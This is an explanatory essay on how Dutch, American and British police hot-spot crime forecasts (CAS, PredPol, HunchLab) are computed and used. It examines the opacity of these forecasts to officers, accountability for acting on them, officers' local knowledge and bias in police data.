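# Accountability when police act on hot-spot forecasts they cannot interpret

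## How a hot-spot forecast is made and reaches a patrol

Hot-spot forecasting uses records of past crime to estimate where and when further crime is most likely. Police forces in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain began using it in the 2010s to decide where to send patrols. The software divides a city into a grid of small squares, calculates a figure for each and colours the squares with the highest figures on a map. Police staff then turn the map into patrol instructions, which usually come without a reason and can be as short as a type of crime, a day, a four-hour period and the name of a neighbourhood.

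An officer who receives such an instruction might drive to the red square, find an ordinary residential street and see two young men standing beside a van. She would not know whether the square is red because of two burglaries there last week or because of the kind of household that lives there. What can she judge for herself about the street and the men? Who is accountable if she stops the wrong person, or if someone breaks into a house two streets away while she waits? And if she follows the map shift after shift, how does that affect her autonomy, her capacity to set and defend her own decisions?

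A hot spot is a small area where crime concentrates. Police analysts mapped hot spots by hand long before they had forecasting software. A hot-spot forecast is a statistical estimate of how likely a type of crime is in one square of a grid, called a cell, during a set period, called the time window. In the Dutch system, the time window ranged from two weeks down to a few hours. A flagged cell is one that the software marks as high risk.

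Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) distinguish "predictive mapping", which forecasts crime by place, from "predictive identification", which estimates whether a particular person will commit a crime or fall victim to one. Chicago's police have scored individuals, whereas the Dutch police's national system scored places. Justice Minister Van Weel stressed in answers to the Dutch lower house that the system's output never concerned a person or a population group (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK) aan de Minister van Justitie*, 2026). But its inputs included the number of known suspects who lived near each cell, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the Dutch government's public description of the software.

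### How CAS scored a cell

The Dutch police's own data scientists developed the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021), a study based on 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, traces the project to 2012. The developers were inspired by the American product PredPol, but national management wanted a system that would not require the police to share sensitive data with an outside company. Local teams tried CAS in 2015, and in May 2017 *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (DutchNews, 2017) reported a plan to introduce it nationwide by the end of that year.

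The Algorithm Register, DutchNews and *Predictive policing*, the Police Academy's evaluation of the pilot by Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst (2017), give the size of a cell as 125 by 125 metres. That is 15,625 square metres, or a block or two of a Dutch city. Waardenburg gives the size as "125m2", almost certainly a slip, since a square of that area would be about 11 metres on a side, little more than one house.

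For each cell, the developers compiled three years of fortnightly snapshots. (Waardenburg counts 76 snapshots and Mali and colleagues count 78, the number of fortnights in three years.) Each snapshot held 47 predictors and a record of whether the crime in question occurred in the next two weeks. Nineteen predictors described the population, such as the number of one-parent households, the average house price and the average age of residents. The other 28 described crime, such as the time since the last burglary and the number of burglaries in the past two weeks. Mali and colleagues' total of 83 variables consists of the 19 population predictors, 28 crime predictors for burglary, another 28 for street robbery, and eight technical fields used for the maps.

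The method was logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the chance of an event that either happens or does not:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ))

Here p is the probability of at least one crime in the cell, each xᵢ is the value of one predictor, and each bᵢ is the weight of that predictor. The constant b₀ sets the score of a cell whose predictors are all zero. Training finds the weights that best fit the three years of snapshots, and the model then scores a cell by putting its current predictor values into the formula.

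In an example with invented weights, the constant is −6. Two burglaries in the past fortnight add 0.8 each, and the make-up of the local population adds 0.9. The sum is −6 + 1.6 + 0.9 = −3.5, which the formula turns into a probability of about 3%. Without the two additions, the probability would be about 0.25%. A second street where burglaries add 0.9 and population adds 1.6 would have the same sum, probability and colour on the map, although an officer might want to do something quite different there.

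The police coloured only the 3% of cells with the highest scores, red for the top percentile and then orange and yellow. In Amsterdam, this was 298 of the 9,918 cells left after the developers removed water, pasture and other uninhabited squares. The colours show how a cell ranks against the others, so a red cell can still have a low probability of crime. Mali and colleagues checked 98 fortnightly burglary forecasts for Amsterdam from the end of 2011 to September 2015. On average, 13.5% of burglaries fell inside flagged cells, 4.5 times what chance would give. When they also counted burglaries in adjacent cells as hits, they found 30.6%, compared with the roughly 40% the developers had claimed using that method.

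Those figures imply that about 36 of Amsterdam's roughly 266 burglaries per fortnight fell in the 298 flagged cells, so at most about one flagged cell in eight had a burglary in a given two weeks. An officer spends only a fraction of a shift in any one of those cells. Patrols may have prevented a few burglaries, though most Amsterdam districts did not yet use the system. The flagged cells also changed little from one forecast to the next. Over those 44 months, 85% of the inhabited cells were never in the top 3%, while a small group of cells appeared there in more than three quarters of the forecasts.

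CAS changed over time, so a claim about one version may not hold for another. The evaluators wrote that the system used both logistic regression and artificial neural networks, which are layered models whose weights are harder to read. Waardenburg and the register mention only the regression. According to the minister, CAS last used population data in 2022. The version in the register uses fewer indicators, mainly the number of incidents of a given crime in or around the cell over twelve weeks and the number of known suspects living nearby. The field studies of Dutch police work concern the older model, which had 47 predictors.

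### How PredPol scored a cell

PredPol came out of research by mathematicians and criminologists in California, and Los Angeles began to use it in 2011. It divided the city into square boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side. The sociologist Benbouzid points out in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation* that the company kept its source code a trade secret. Public knowledge of the method therefore comes from papers its founders published.

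The idea comes from seismology. A large earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby for a while, and criminologists had observed something similar in burglary: after one break-in, the same house and its neighbours run a higher risk for some weeks. The statistical name for such a pattern is a self-exciting process, one in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) gives the version that PredPol's researchers published in 2015:

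λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^−ω(t − tᵢ)

The expected crime rate in a cell at time t is λ(t). The first term, μ, is the cell's background rate, or chronic level of crime. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the cell, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the rate, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. Added up over time, the increase from a single crime is θ, the expected number of follow-on crimes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cell has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 per day. A burglary this morning adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which doubles the rate to 0.04. After a week the addition has halved and the rate is about 0.03. After a month the rate is 0.021. So a cell can reach the top of the list because it always has a lot of crime, or because it has just had some.

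In this version the bump stays inside the cell. In the researchers' earlier formula, from 2011, which Benbouzid sets out, it also spread to the surrounding area, weakening with distance. The software estimates the values by expectation-maximisation. It uses the current values to calculate the probability that each crime was an aftershock of an earlier one, then uses those probabilities to recalculate the values, and repeats both steps until the values settle. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) adds that PredPol fitted them to the preceding 180 days of crime data and kept updating them.

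Researchers disagree about how much the aftershock term improves on an ordinary hot-spot map. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) cites a 2014 test by George Mohler, one of PredPol's researchers, in which the full model beat both a map of fixed hot spots and a model of aftershocks alone. Benbouzid asked David Marsan, the French seismologist whose algorithm had inspired the Californian team, to run his own version on Chicago crime data from one of the team's papers. Marsan found that aftershocks contributed only 1.7% to explaining later crimes in his best model, and he doubted that the method could do better than a simple hot-spot map. Both results can be true, since the full model may be better by only a small margin. But if Marsan is right, most of such a forecast is the chronic level of crime in a place, which local officers often know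 already.

PredPol used no population data, and in that respect its published formula is far simpler than CAS. Both systems estimate recorded crime, which is only part of the crime that takes place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* describes a feedback loop that can occur with PredPol, in which officers go to the flagged cells, discover incidents there, and add them to the data used for the next forecast. With CAS, the police did not systematically record where they had patrolled, so when a patrol scared off a burglar, the data showed only a flagged cell without a burglary. Mali and colleagues expected this to make later forecasts worse, because the model would adjust as if its forecast had been wrong.

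### Who uses place forecasts in 2026

Los Angeles ended its PredPol programme in spring 2020. The company behind it renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, an American firm best known for gunshot detection, took over its engineers and patents. The Dutch police withdrew CAS in December 2025 after an internal review.

The practice continues under other names. SoundThinking sells software that directs patrols to places at risk of crime. In Britain, Amnesty International reported in 2025 that most police forces had used some form of place forecasting. That August, the government announced an interactive crime map for England and Wales that would forecast where crime is likely. It aims to have the map running by 2030.

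### From crime report to patrol

Many people make decisions between a burglary and the patrol that follows from it. The Dutch chain of decisions is the best documented.

A hot-spot forecast starts when a resident reports a break-in and an officer records it. A family that was out all day can give only a range, say from eight in the morning to six in the evening, so someone has to decide which time the forecast will use. Staff at the station where Waardenburg did her fieldwork concluded from the police files that the developers used the earliest time, which would explain why so many burglary forecasts fell in the morning.

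The data scientists choose which variables from the database go into the model. According to Mali and colleagues, a variable had to be available and linkable to a cell, have some predictive value, and be lawful to use. Availability mattered most in the national pilot. The national database held fewer variables than Amsterdam's, so CAS ran on about a third of the predictors it had used in Amsterdam, and crime history largely determined the forecasts.

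After that, the software automatically extracted new data, rebuilt the model and drew new maps, every two weeks during the pilot and weekly later on. The only human choice left at this stage was what share of cells to colour, which was a matter of policy rather than statistics. With a larger share, more burglaries would have fallen in coloured cells, but no team could have patrolled that many cells.

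An intelligence officer then opened the map. Intelligence officers are police staff who analyse data and turn forecasts into advice for managers and patrols. The officer chose which forecasts to pass on and what to add from police files. Reading all of one station's forecasts, for four types of crime and every four-hour window of the week, took 168 menu selections.

Managers decided whether and when to deploy people. At the station Waardenburg studied, they once placed a specialised team in an area for two weeks based on burglary forecasts. Elsewhere, managers in Groningen-Noord, one of the four pilot teams, saw that burglary risk peaked during the late shift and tried to move officers to that shift, but failed. The planners refused to breach working-hours law, even though the regional leadership had given permission, and officers invoked their own rostering rules.

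The last step before a patrol goes out is the briefing, which each of the four pilot teams handled differently. Enschede showed a notice at the briefing or handed out a small map, and left the rest to the officers. Hoefkade, in The Hague, gave a few officers a booklet of places and times. Groningen-Noord set aside whole shifts for forecast work and issued orders that officers had to report on. In Hoorn, the neighbourhood officer wrote the orders and a coordinator was supposed to hand them out, but this often did not happen. The result was nearly always extra patrols at the given place and time.

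The officer on patrol still has discretion, the lawful freedom to choose whether and how to act. She may drive through the square, park in it, talk to residents or leave for an emergency call. Mali and colleagues use a Dutch term that translates as "professional room". Under their narrow definition, officers may vary what they do only for reasons related to the task, and must be able to justify the choice afterwards. In the pilot, they often found a looser, personal freedom to follow or ignore the forecast.

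### Accountability and responsibility

Accountability centres on the duty to justify a choice afterwards. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A patrol officer's forum can be her manager, a complaints body or a criminal court. A police force answers to other forums, including parliament and the data protection authority.

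Responsibility, by contrast, means being the person or organisation properly blamed, credited or required to answer for an outcome. An officer may have to account for a stop without deserving blame for it, while a developer who built a careless model may deserve blame even if no forum ever asks for an explanation.

A Dutch police officer told Waardenburg that forecasts had once come as just a notice of increased burglary risk, in the hope that officers would drive around there a little. Later, managers wanted a report at the end of the shift, and officers would tell them that they had been there and had seen nothing. The Dutch chain therefore had Bovens's elements of an actor, a forum and an explanation of sorts. The officer could report that she had been in the cell and what she had done there, but neither she nor the intelligence officer who had passed on the forecast could explain why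 that cell had been chosen over the next one, because the developers had supplied a list of the predictors without showing which of them had produced a given forecast.

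## What it means that officers cannot interpret a forecast

A forecast is opaque when the person using it cannot find out why the software produced it. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. Companies and public agencies keep their methods secret, users lack the training to follow a method even when they can see it, and some models are so large and complex that their own makers cannot follow them. In each case, who could address the opacity depends partly on who cannot understand the forecast.

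Secrecy can prevent outsiders from interpreting a forecast. PredPol withheld its source code from the public, but its engineers could read it, and a contract or a court order could have given others access. Officers may also lack the training to interpret a model. If the Dutch police had handed out the weights in CAS, a data scientist could have used them to work out a cell's score, but most patrol officers could not have. One police manager at the station where Waardenburg did her fieldwork told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." A statistics course or a colleague who can explain the model in plain terms might help him, but neither helps when a model is too complex for anyone to understand. Waardenburg gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016, whose developers could not explain exactly how it had arrived at its winning strategies.

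Forecasts may also be opaque to the people whom police stop or watch. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* defines an algorithm as opaque if decision-makers or affected people cannot easily learn how much any one fact contributed to the result, or if they cannot easily understand what part the result played in the decision. A man whom an officer questions on his street could know all 47 of CAS's predictors and still not know that a forecast had brought the officer there.

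### A readable model that staff could not read

A forecast can be opaque to officers even when the model behind it is relatively simple. CAS used logistic regression, one of the more readable methods in machine learning, but the intelligence officers saw only a coloured map. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show how the system had arrived at each forecast. One of them, whom Waardenburg calls Tom, wanted to know whether last week counted for more than a year ago. Maya pointed out that only a few of the many variables would have turned a given cell red, and she wanted to know which. Wendy would have been satisfied with the top three variables.

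The data scientists replied with the list of variables, which did not help Maya because it was the same for every cell. They also said that the algorithm did not easily show how it reached a forecast, and that finding patterns among so many variables took mathematics probably beyond human reasoning.

That answer treats finding the weights and scoring a cell as one task. Finding the weights requires a computer, but the score of a single cell is then only a sum, and software that can add up the terms can also print them. Waardenburg writes that the size of the data and the number of forecasts made the system opaque in practice even to its developers. Nobody could have followed every forecast by hand, but Maya was asking about one cell at a time.

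None of Burrell's three sources of opacity fits this case well. The developers were willing to explain their basic technique, reading a top three requires little statistical training, and the model was fairly simple. The developers had not built the display and did not think the staff needed one. One data scientist told Waardenburg that intelligence officers did not need to interpret model parameters: "they just get the maps."

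This matters for accountability. If nobody can follow a model, the police have to justify having chosen it. If the model is readable and the staff still get no reasons, the police also have to justify leaving the reasons out. (The excuse of complexity would be stronger for the neural networks that CAS may also have used.)

### Two streets with the same score

Suppose an intelligence officer opens the map and finds two red cells, one on Molenstraat and one on Parkweg. Both cells' scores start from a constant of −6 (the weights in this example are invented). On Molenstraat, burglaries in the past fortnight add 2.5, and the population variables add nothing. On Parkweg, nobody has reported a burglary for a long time, but the population variables add 2.5.

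Molenstraat: −6 + 2.5 + 0 = −3.5

Parkweg: −6 + 0 + 2.5 = −3.5

Both sums correspond to a probability of about 3%, and both cells are the same red. An intelligence officer whom Waardenburg calls Fred explained why he needed to tell such cells apart. If a cell was red only because many crimes had happened there, he could suggest that officers drive around the area. If it was red because of demographic data, such as data showing that there was a lot of money there, officers should warn residents and get them to prevent burglaries themselves, for example with better locks.

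This rule of thumb is sensible. The extra risk after a burglary fades within weeks, so a few well-timed patrols on Molenstraat might cover much of it. The make-up of Parkweg's population will hardly change in a year. No team can keep a car there that long, but a better lock works every night.

But Fred's rule treats the reason the model flagged a street as the reason burglars go there, and the two can differ. The model flagged Molenstraat because of two recent burglaries, but the burglars may have gone there because the back doors have weak locks. In that case, the residents of Molenstraat need the warning too. On Parkweg, the number of one-parent households might have raised the score without being a cause of burglary. Those households may tend to live in rented flats with old doors, or in homes that stand empty during working hours. A regression finds variables that go together with burglary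 in past data, which is enough for a forecast. Deciding what to do about burglary also requires some idea of what would happen if the police changed something, which the model's weights do not show.

The police expected intelligence officers to fill this gap. According to Waardenburg, the pilot's evaluators proposed that these officers "actualise" forecasts by adjusting them to local changes such as the arrest of a burglar, "interpret" them by adding details such as common methods, and "explain" them by finding the causes. As an example of explaining, Dennis, the lead developer, suggested that burglars in an area with drug problems might be addicts, who tend not to prepare much, so perhaps the houses there had poor hinges and locks. An officer could check this guess by looking at the doors. But the guess would be just as reasonable if the cell had turned red for a different reason, so it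 does not explain why the cell was flagged.

### The argument that opaque forecasts are unjustified

So far, opacity looks like an inconvenience that makes it harder to choose a response. The legal scholar Tatiana Cutts (2023), in *Supervising Automated Decisions*, makes a stronger claim. Her target is the belief that a human who takes the final decision can correct for a poor prediction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this view in 2016, when it upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis. The trial judge had consulted COMPAS, commercial software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend by a method that its owner keeps secret. The court found this acceptable because the score was only one consideration among several. Written out in full, the argument in Cutts's summary runs as follows:

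1. Anyone who decides how to treat other people must give each piece of evidence its proper weight.
2. To give a prediction its proper weight, a decision-maker needs to know the reasons for it.
3. Opaque software does not supply those reasons.
4. So a decision-maker who uses opaque software cannot weigh its predictions properly, and a policy of deciding in this way is unjustified, however closely humans are involved.

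The argument depends on the second premise, and Molenstraat shows why someone might accept it. A patrol officer who took the report of both burglaries there already knows that the street is at risk. When she sees it in red on the map, she may take this as further evidence, but the cell is red because of the same two burglaries. If she counts them twice, her sum is −6 + 2.5 + 2.5 = −1, a probability of about 27%, when the right figure is still 3%. On Parkweg, she would learn something new from the red cell. She cannot know which situation she is in unless she knows what raised the score.

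An obvious objection is that people often rightly rely on instruments they do not understand. A nurse, for example, can use a thermometer without knowing how it works. Cutts cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who observed that good results can be grounds for trusting people's judgements even when those people cannot explain how they reached them. She also describes a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, in which an equation using only school rank and an aptitude test predicted the grades of 162 college freshmen slightly better than university counsellors did, though the counsellors had interviews and many more test results to go on.

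In the body of her chapter, Cutts accepts much of this objection, so her conclusion is narrower than the summary suggests. She discusses TrueAllele, a program that works out whose DNA is in a mixed sample. A murder defendant in Pennsylvania argued that no outside scientist could check it because the code was secret. The court replied that scientists can test a program's reliability without seeing its code, and Cutts agrees, provided the test is robust. She argues that programs making predictions of this kind should be judged by whether they are at least as accurate as unaided people and by how their errors fall on different groups. In her view, people should consistently follow a program that passes, resisting the urge to adjust its results, and should not use one that fails.

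A track record answers the second premise for someone who knows nothing else about a street. In Amsterdam, at most about one flagged cell in eight had a burglary in a given fortnight, and anyone who knows this can give a red square a sensible weight without knowing why it is red. But a patrol officer usually knows other things. If her colleagues arrested Molenstraat's burglar last night, after the software drew the map, she should lower her estimate for that street. Cutts's advice to leave the result alone is better suited to a DNA match, where an examiner's hunch adds little, than to a week-old forecast for a street the officer knows. She needs at least a rough idea of what went into the forecast to combine it with her own knowledge.

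Even where a track record could replace reasons, it has to cover the kind of people the tool is used on and the purpose it is used for. Two of Cutts's medical examples show mismatches. Doctors use formulas to set the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In most of the studies behind these formulas, more than 95% of the patients were white European, and the formulas give black patients too low a dose. The Opioid Risk Tool is a questionnaire that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Its author designed it to help doctors spot patients who needed closer observation during treatment, but some doctors use a high score to refuse or withdraw the drugs.

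CAS raises both problems. The Amsterdam hit rate may not hold elsewhere, especially since the national pilot used only about a third of the predictors. Staff at Waardenburg's station found forecasts of car burglary in places where cars were not allowed, but when one of them reported this, Dennis replied that the place really was a parking area. The staff also suggested another way to calculate the times of burglaries, and the data scientists answered that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. Comparing both methods against later burglaries with known times could have shown which worked better at that station.

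The hit rate also measures only how often burglaries happen in red cells, not how many of them a passing police car prevents or whether a letter about locks would prevent more. The figure of 4.5 times chance compares CAS with flagging cells at random, whereas Cutts's test would compare it with the places local officers would have chosen themselves. A forecast could easily beat chance and still be no better than an experienced sergeant at choosing where to patrol.

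### Sending a patrol and stopping a person

Cutts sets additional conditions for predictions of what the person affected by a decision will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Besides being accurate, such a prediction must rest only on what that person has done, and the person must have had a fair chance to learn that such conduct could have these consequences. To check this, someone has to know which facts produced the prediction.

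Cutts takes her reason from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a city that must dig up hazardous waste. The work puts residents at some risk, but officials can justify it if they fence off the site and warn people, so that everyone has a real opportunity to avoid the danger. Cutts argues that when the state places a burden on people for the good of others, they should likewise be able to avoid it through their own choices wherever possible. A score that counts a defendant's family background takes that opportunity away. She wants judges to give no weight to a prediction that includes such facts, because giving it slightly less weight would not solve the problem.

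Hot-spot forecasts can fall into either of her categories, depending on what an officer does with them. The more permissive category includes predictions about social need and the use of public resources, and deciding where to send a patrol car resembles these. Nobody on the street has to do anything when the car drives past. If the forecast is wrong, the police have mostly lost time they could have spent elsewhere. So a well-tested forecast can justify a patrol even if the officer knows little about the reasons behind the forecast.

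A stop is different because the officer places the burden on one person. If she stops a man partly because the cell is red, she is treating a forecast about a place as evidence about him. The Molenstraat forecast is based on burglaries that other people may have committed, and the Parkweg forecast is based on facts about the residents. He could not have changed either by behaving differently. By Cutts's standard, the officer should give the red cell no weight when deciding whether to stop him, whatever the legal grounds for a stop may be.

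A burglary is unlikely during any one patrol, even in a red cell. Suppose one red cell in eight has a burglary during a fortnight, and burglaries are spread evenly over the day and week. A fortnight contains 84 four-hour periods, so the chance of a burglary in any given period is about 1 in 670. CAS picked out the riskier periods, so the true chance during a patrol would be higher. But even if it were ten times higher, there would be no burglary during 66 patrols out of 67, and the men an officer happens to see beside a van would still be very unlikely to be burglars.

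An officer can stop someone for what she sees him do, and then the forecast only explains why she was there to see it. But more officers on a street have more chances to notice something suspicious and stop someone, so the residents of a red cell bear a burden even if no officer ever mentions the map. This burden is slight for a single patrol but much heavier in the few Amsterdam cells that CAS flagged in most of its forecasts. Someone who lives in one of them could reasonably ask why the police are always there, and a good hit rate would be only part of the answer. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* argues that opaque algorithms can make police less trustworthy even if the algorithms are fair and more accurate than people, because citizens who depend on the police also need adequate reason to believe that the police are competent and responsive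 to their needs.

### What a useful explanation would show

Much technical work on explanation aims to show how an algorithm produced its output. Vrieling (2021), in *Using Explanations to Foster Values*, a master's thesis based on interviews with experts about predictive policing, argues that such explanations may be incomprehensible to the people who receive them or irrelevant to their needs. He proposes broader explanations that are fitted to their audience and also cover how the organisation uses the software. The Dutch case partly supports his argument. A printout of 47 weights would have been little use to Fred, but he did want one technical detail. He said it would really help his work to see, for each forecast, whether it rested mainly on police data or on demographic data.

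For a logistic regression, the software could have provided this with little extra calculation. The display should show how far each term is from its average, because some terms are large in every cell. If house prices add 1.2 to the score of one cell but 1.0 to the score of an average cell, they add only 0.2 to the difference between the two. Predictors that rise and fall together cause a second problem. CAS included both the number of male and the number of female inhabitants of a cell, which are nearly always similar, and a regression can divide the weight between such a pair almost arbitrarily. A list of the top three predictors might then rank one of them highly and leave out the other for no meaningful reason. Adding up all the population terms and all the crime terms gives a more stable result, and it is also the division that Fred asked for.

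When a model is harder to read or its code is secret, an analyst can change the inputs and see how the score changes. Cuts recommends this counterfactual method for explaining a prediction. If the analyst removes the recent burglaries from Molenstraat, its probability falls from about 3% to 0.25%. If she sets the same variables to zero on Parkweg, nothing changes. She can do this without seeing the weights, but she needs permission to run the software on altered data, which an officer with a finished map does not have.

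A patrol instruction could then include facts like these: two burglaries in the past nine days account for most of this score; the added risk usually fades within a few weeks; about one in eight cells like this one has a burglary in a fortnight; the forecast includes nothing reported since Sunday. An officer could use them to avoid counting the burglaries twice, decide when to stop going there, keep the risk in proportion and take into account the arrest she heard about last night. A resident who complains about constant patrols would need other information, such as how often the police have flagged the street, who decided to act on the forecasts and whether burglary has gone down.

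Another approach is to use a model based on features an officer can see. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* contrasts PredPol, which used only past crime data, with Risk Terrain Modeling, developed by the Rutgers criminologists Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy. Their method scores a place by whether it has features thought to cause crime, and the results suggest remedies aimed at those features. It does not forecast when a crime will happen, so it is less suited to planning patrols.

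In one New Jersey project on shootings, the features included retail businesses, the addresses of known gang members and arrests for the sale or possession of drugs. These are easier to discuss than a coloured square, but they do not necessarily cause shootings. Drug arrests, for example, depend partly on where officers have looked for drugs. Someone who knows the neighbourhood still has to judge whether a feature has anything to do with the shootings there.

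## What officers know that a forecast leaves out

A patrol officer who has worked the same streets for years knows things about them that aren't in any crime database. She might know that the back gate of a block of flats never locks, that one family goes away every August, and that the two men beside the van are plasterers who have been at number 14 all week. She may have heard this morning that a burglar who used to work the area is out of prison. She may also suspect that thieves choose a particular row of houses because a footpath lets them leave unseen.

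*Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) describes craft knowledge as what experienced officers know about who will be where and when, how people will react, and how an officer's own actions will affect possible offenders. In the paper's example, an algorithm might treat all street corners with an all-night takeaway and a bus stop within 400 feet as alike, whereas a local officer knows who waits for which bus and at what time.

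Treating similar places alike is also an advantage. CAS scored every inhabited grid square in Amsterdam with the same weights, and no officer knows thousands of squares well enough to rank them. A database also keeps a record of a burglary on a quiet street two winters ago, during someone else's shift. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* points out that, with enough such records, software can find patterns that people would often overlook.

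An officer's memory is selective. She will probably remember one stabbing she attended better than twenty car thefts her colleagues recorded. *Chasing Ghosts?* (Ratcliffe and McCullagh, 2001) compared officers' impressions with recorded crime at three police stations on the edge of Nottingham. At one station, officers said that vehicle crime was "all over the ground", but the records showed 19 separate hot spots that together covered less than 7% of the area. The officers there had little enthusiasm for tackling vehicle crime and focused mostly on burglary.

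Officers also get poor feedback on their guesses. If an officer parks on a street for an hour and nothing happens, she cannot tell whether a burglar saw her and left or no burglar was coming. She could do this for ten years and become very confident about where burglars go without getting any better at predicting it.

### Patrol officers in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher studied what happened when officers with this kind of knowledge had to follow a forecast. From June 2015 to January 2016, the Philadelphia police took part in an experiment with HunchLab, forecasting software made by Azavea. For each eight-hour shift, the software flagged three cells per district, each 500 feet square. It forecast property crime during the day in summer and violent crime in the evening in winter. In ten districts at a time, a patrol car was assigned to cover the flagged cells. Eight researchers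 rode along on just over 100 shifts and wrote 101 sets of field notes.

Many officers complained that the cells were in the wrong place or came at the wrong time. One said that a cell on the list was off it two days later, and a homicide then happened there. Two others said they had been sent to roughly the same cells three nights in a row without any violent crime occurring. They also described a homicide about a block outside a flagged cell, after which the cells did not move. One of them said that after something like a shooting, the program "does not put you there the next day". They had good reason to want to go there, since retaliatory shootings can follow nearby.

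But HunchLab did model near repeats, the tendency for further crime to occur close to a recent one, and it had access to up-to-date police data. A homicide could have raised a cell's score and still left it in fourth place. The officers saw only the top three cells in each district, so they could not tell whether the software had ignored the homicide or had counted it and ranked other cells higher.

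The three quiet nights are also weak evidence against the forecast. Violent crime is so rare in any one 500-foot square on any one evening that even the best possible square will nearly always be quiet. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which officers on these patrols had come across a crime of the forecast type in progress.

The same police force readily accepted ordinary crime maps. One supervisor invited the researchers to his district to look at its maps and "see where crime really happens", although HunchLab used the same crime data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers could interpret a map of past crime for themselves, whereas the forecast came with a change in how they had to work. Officers may also have accepted the maps because they are easier to question. An officer can see that a cluster consists of four burglaries, look up the dates and decide whether they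 still matter.

Some of the hostility was mainly about workload rather than craft knowledge, and more accurate forecasts would not have removed it. The department provided no extra cars for the experiment, so each car in a flagged cell left one fewer to answer emergency calls. One officer said he had ten jobs waiting and was hardly going to patrol the cell. Others feared that colleagues would think they were not doing their share.

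A few officers thought the patrols improved their local knowledge. One who had worked in her district for years was surprised by how many of its streets she had never patrolled. Others had more time to talk to residents and hear about recent crimes. Patrolling cells picked at random might have had the same effect, so this benefit does not show that the forecasts were good. The field notes cannot show how common each view was. They record what officers said to a researcher in the back seat, during an experiment the department allowed but was not enthusiastic about.

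### British police who knew how the data were made

The officers in Philadelphia mostly judged the forecasts by what happened in the cells, but some police in Britain doubted the data before they looked at any results. For *The 'uberization of policing'?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 members of four police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including frontline officers, detectives, data analysts and people developing forecasting software. The title comes from a chief inspector who hoped officers would one day receive tasks on their phones, much as Uber drivers do.

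Several of his colleagues were less hopeful because they knew how crimes get recorded. Officers decide whether to record an incident, which offence to call it, and whether to let someone off with a warning. If a resident on Parkweg finds scratches around her lock, one officer might record an attempted burglary and another criminal damage. Only the first record would raise the street's burglary score. One officer with experience in data analysis said that police data show what "is categorised in a specific way" rather than what crime occurs.

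In *Feeding the Machine*, the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh (2017) makes the same point about police forces as a whole. She argues that they produce data as well as use it, and that their priorities and omissions become part of the forecast. Officers who specialised in domestic violence and similar offences told Sandhu and Fussey that software had trouble forecasting these crimes because victims so often do not report them. A street's low score for domestic violence may therefore mean that people there do not call the police.

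Another officer worried that patrols would distort the data: "if you go to hotspots… hotspots get hotter". This is a bigger problem for some crimes than others. Burglary victims usually contact the police themselves, so extra patrols add few burglaries to the records. But drug possession is usually recorded because an officer searched someone, so more patrols can produce more recorded offences even if drug use is the same everywhere. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the effect of biased records on forecasts for Oakland, California, and found that the resulting maps tended to reproduce the racial and ethnic bias in the data. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's summary of their article, warns that forecasting software may amplify this bias.

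One British officer said that police stop young black men disproportionately, so a forecast built on stop-and-search records would direct officers to stop more of them. This objection applies more strongly to forecasts about people than to PredPol, which used only the type, place and time of recorded crimes. But if police discovered some of those crimes only by stopping someone, the same prejudice could still affect the forecast.

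Several interviewees wanted officers to keep the final decision so that they could correct for biased forecasts. This would help if an officer knew that particular records were misleading. But much of the bias in the records comes from officers' own decisions. An officer might ignore a forecast for an estate because the forecast is based on years of unfair stops, then drive there anyway because she thinks of it as a bad area.

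Courts sometimes give weight to such impressions. In 2000, the US Supreme Court held that a person's presence in a "high-crime area" is relevant to whether an officer has enough suspicion to stop them. In *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, Grunwald and Fagan (2019) examined how New York police applied this idea in more than two million stops between 2007 and 2012. Based on their results, they suggest that the court may have been wrong.

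Sandhu and Fussey found their interviewees through senior officers and then through personal recommendations. Many worked with data or digital technology, so they probably knew more about its flaws than most patrol officers. What they said about forecasts may also differ from what they would do with one during a busy shift.

Kent Police, whose trial of PredPol was among the best known, did not renew its licence, and other UK forces also stopped using the product after unsuccessful trials and public controversy. For *Beyond Use-Cases* (2024), Kearney, Hron and colleagues interviewed 40 Police Scotland employees between July and September 2023 about how they would like to use data in future. Hardly anyone favoured forecasting maps. The few who wanted predictive tools mostly wanted help allocating staff and planning routes. Others asked for much simpler tools, such as a single search that would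 look up a person in every police database.

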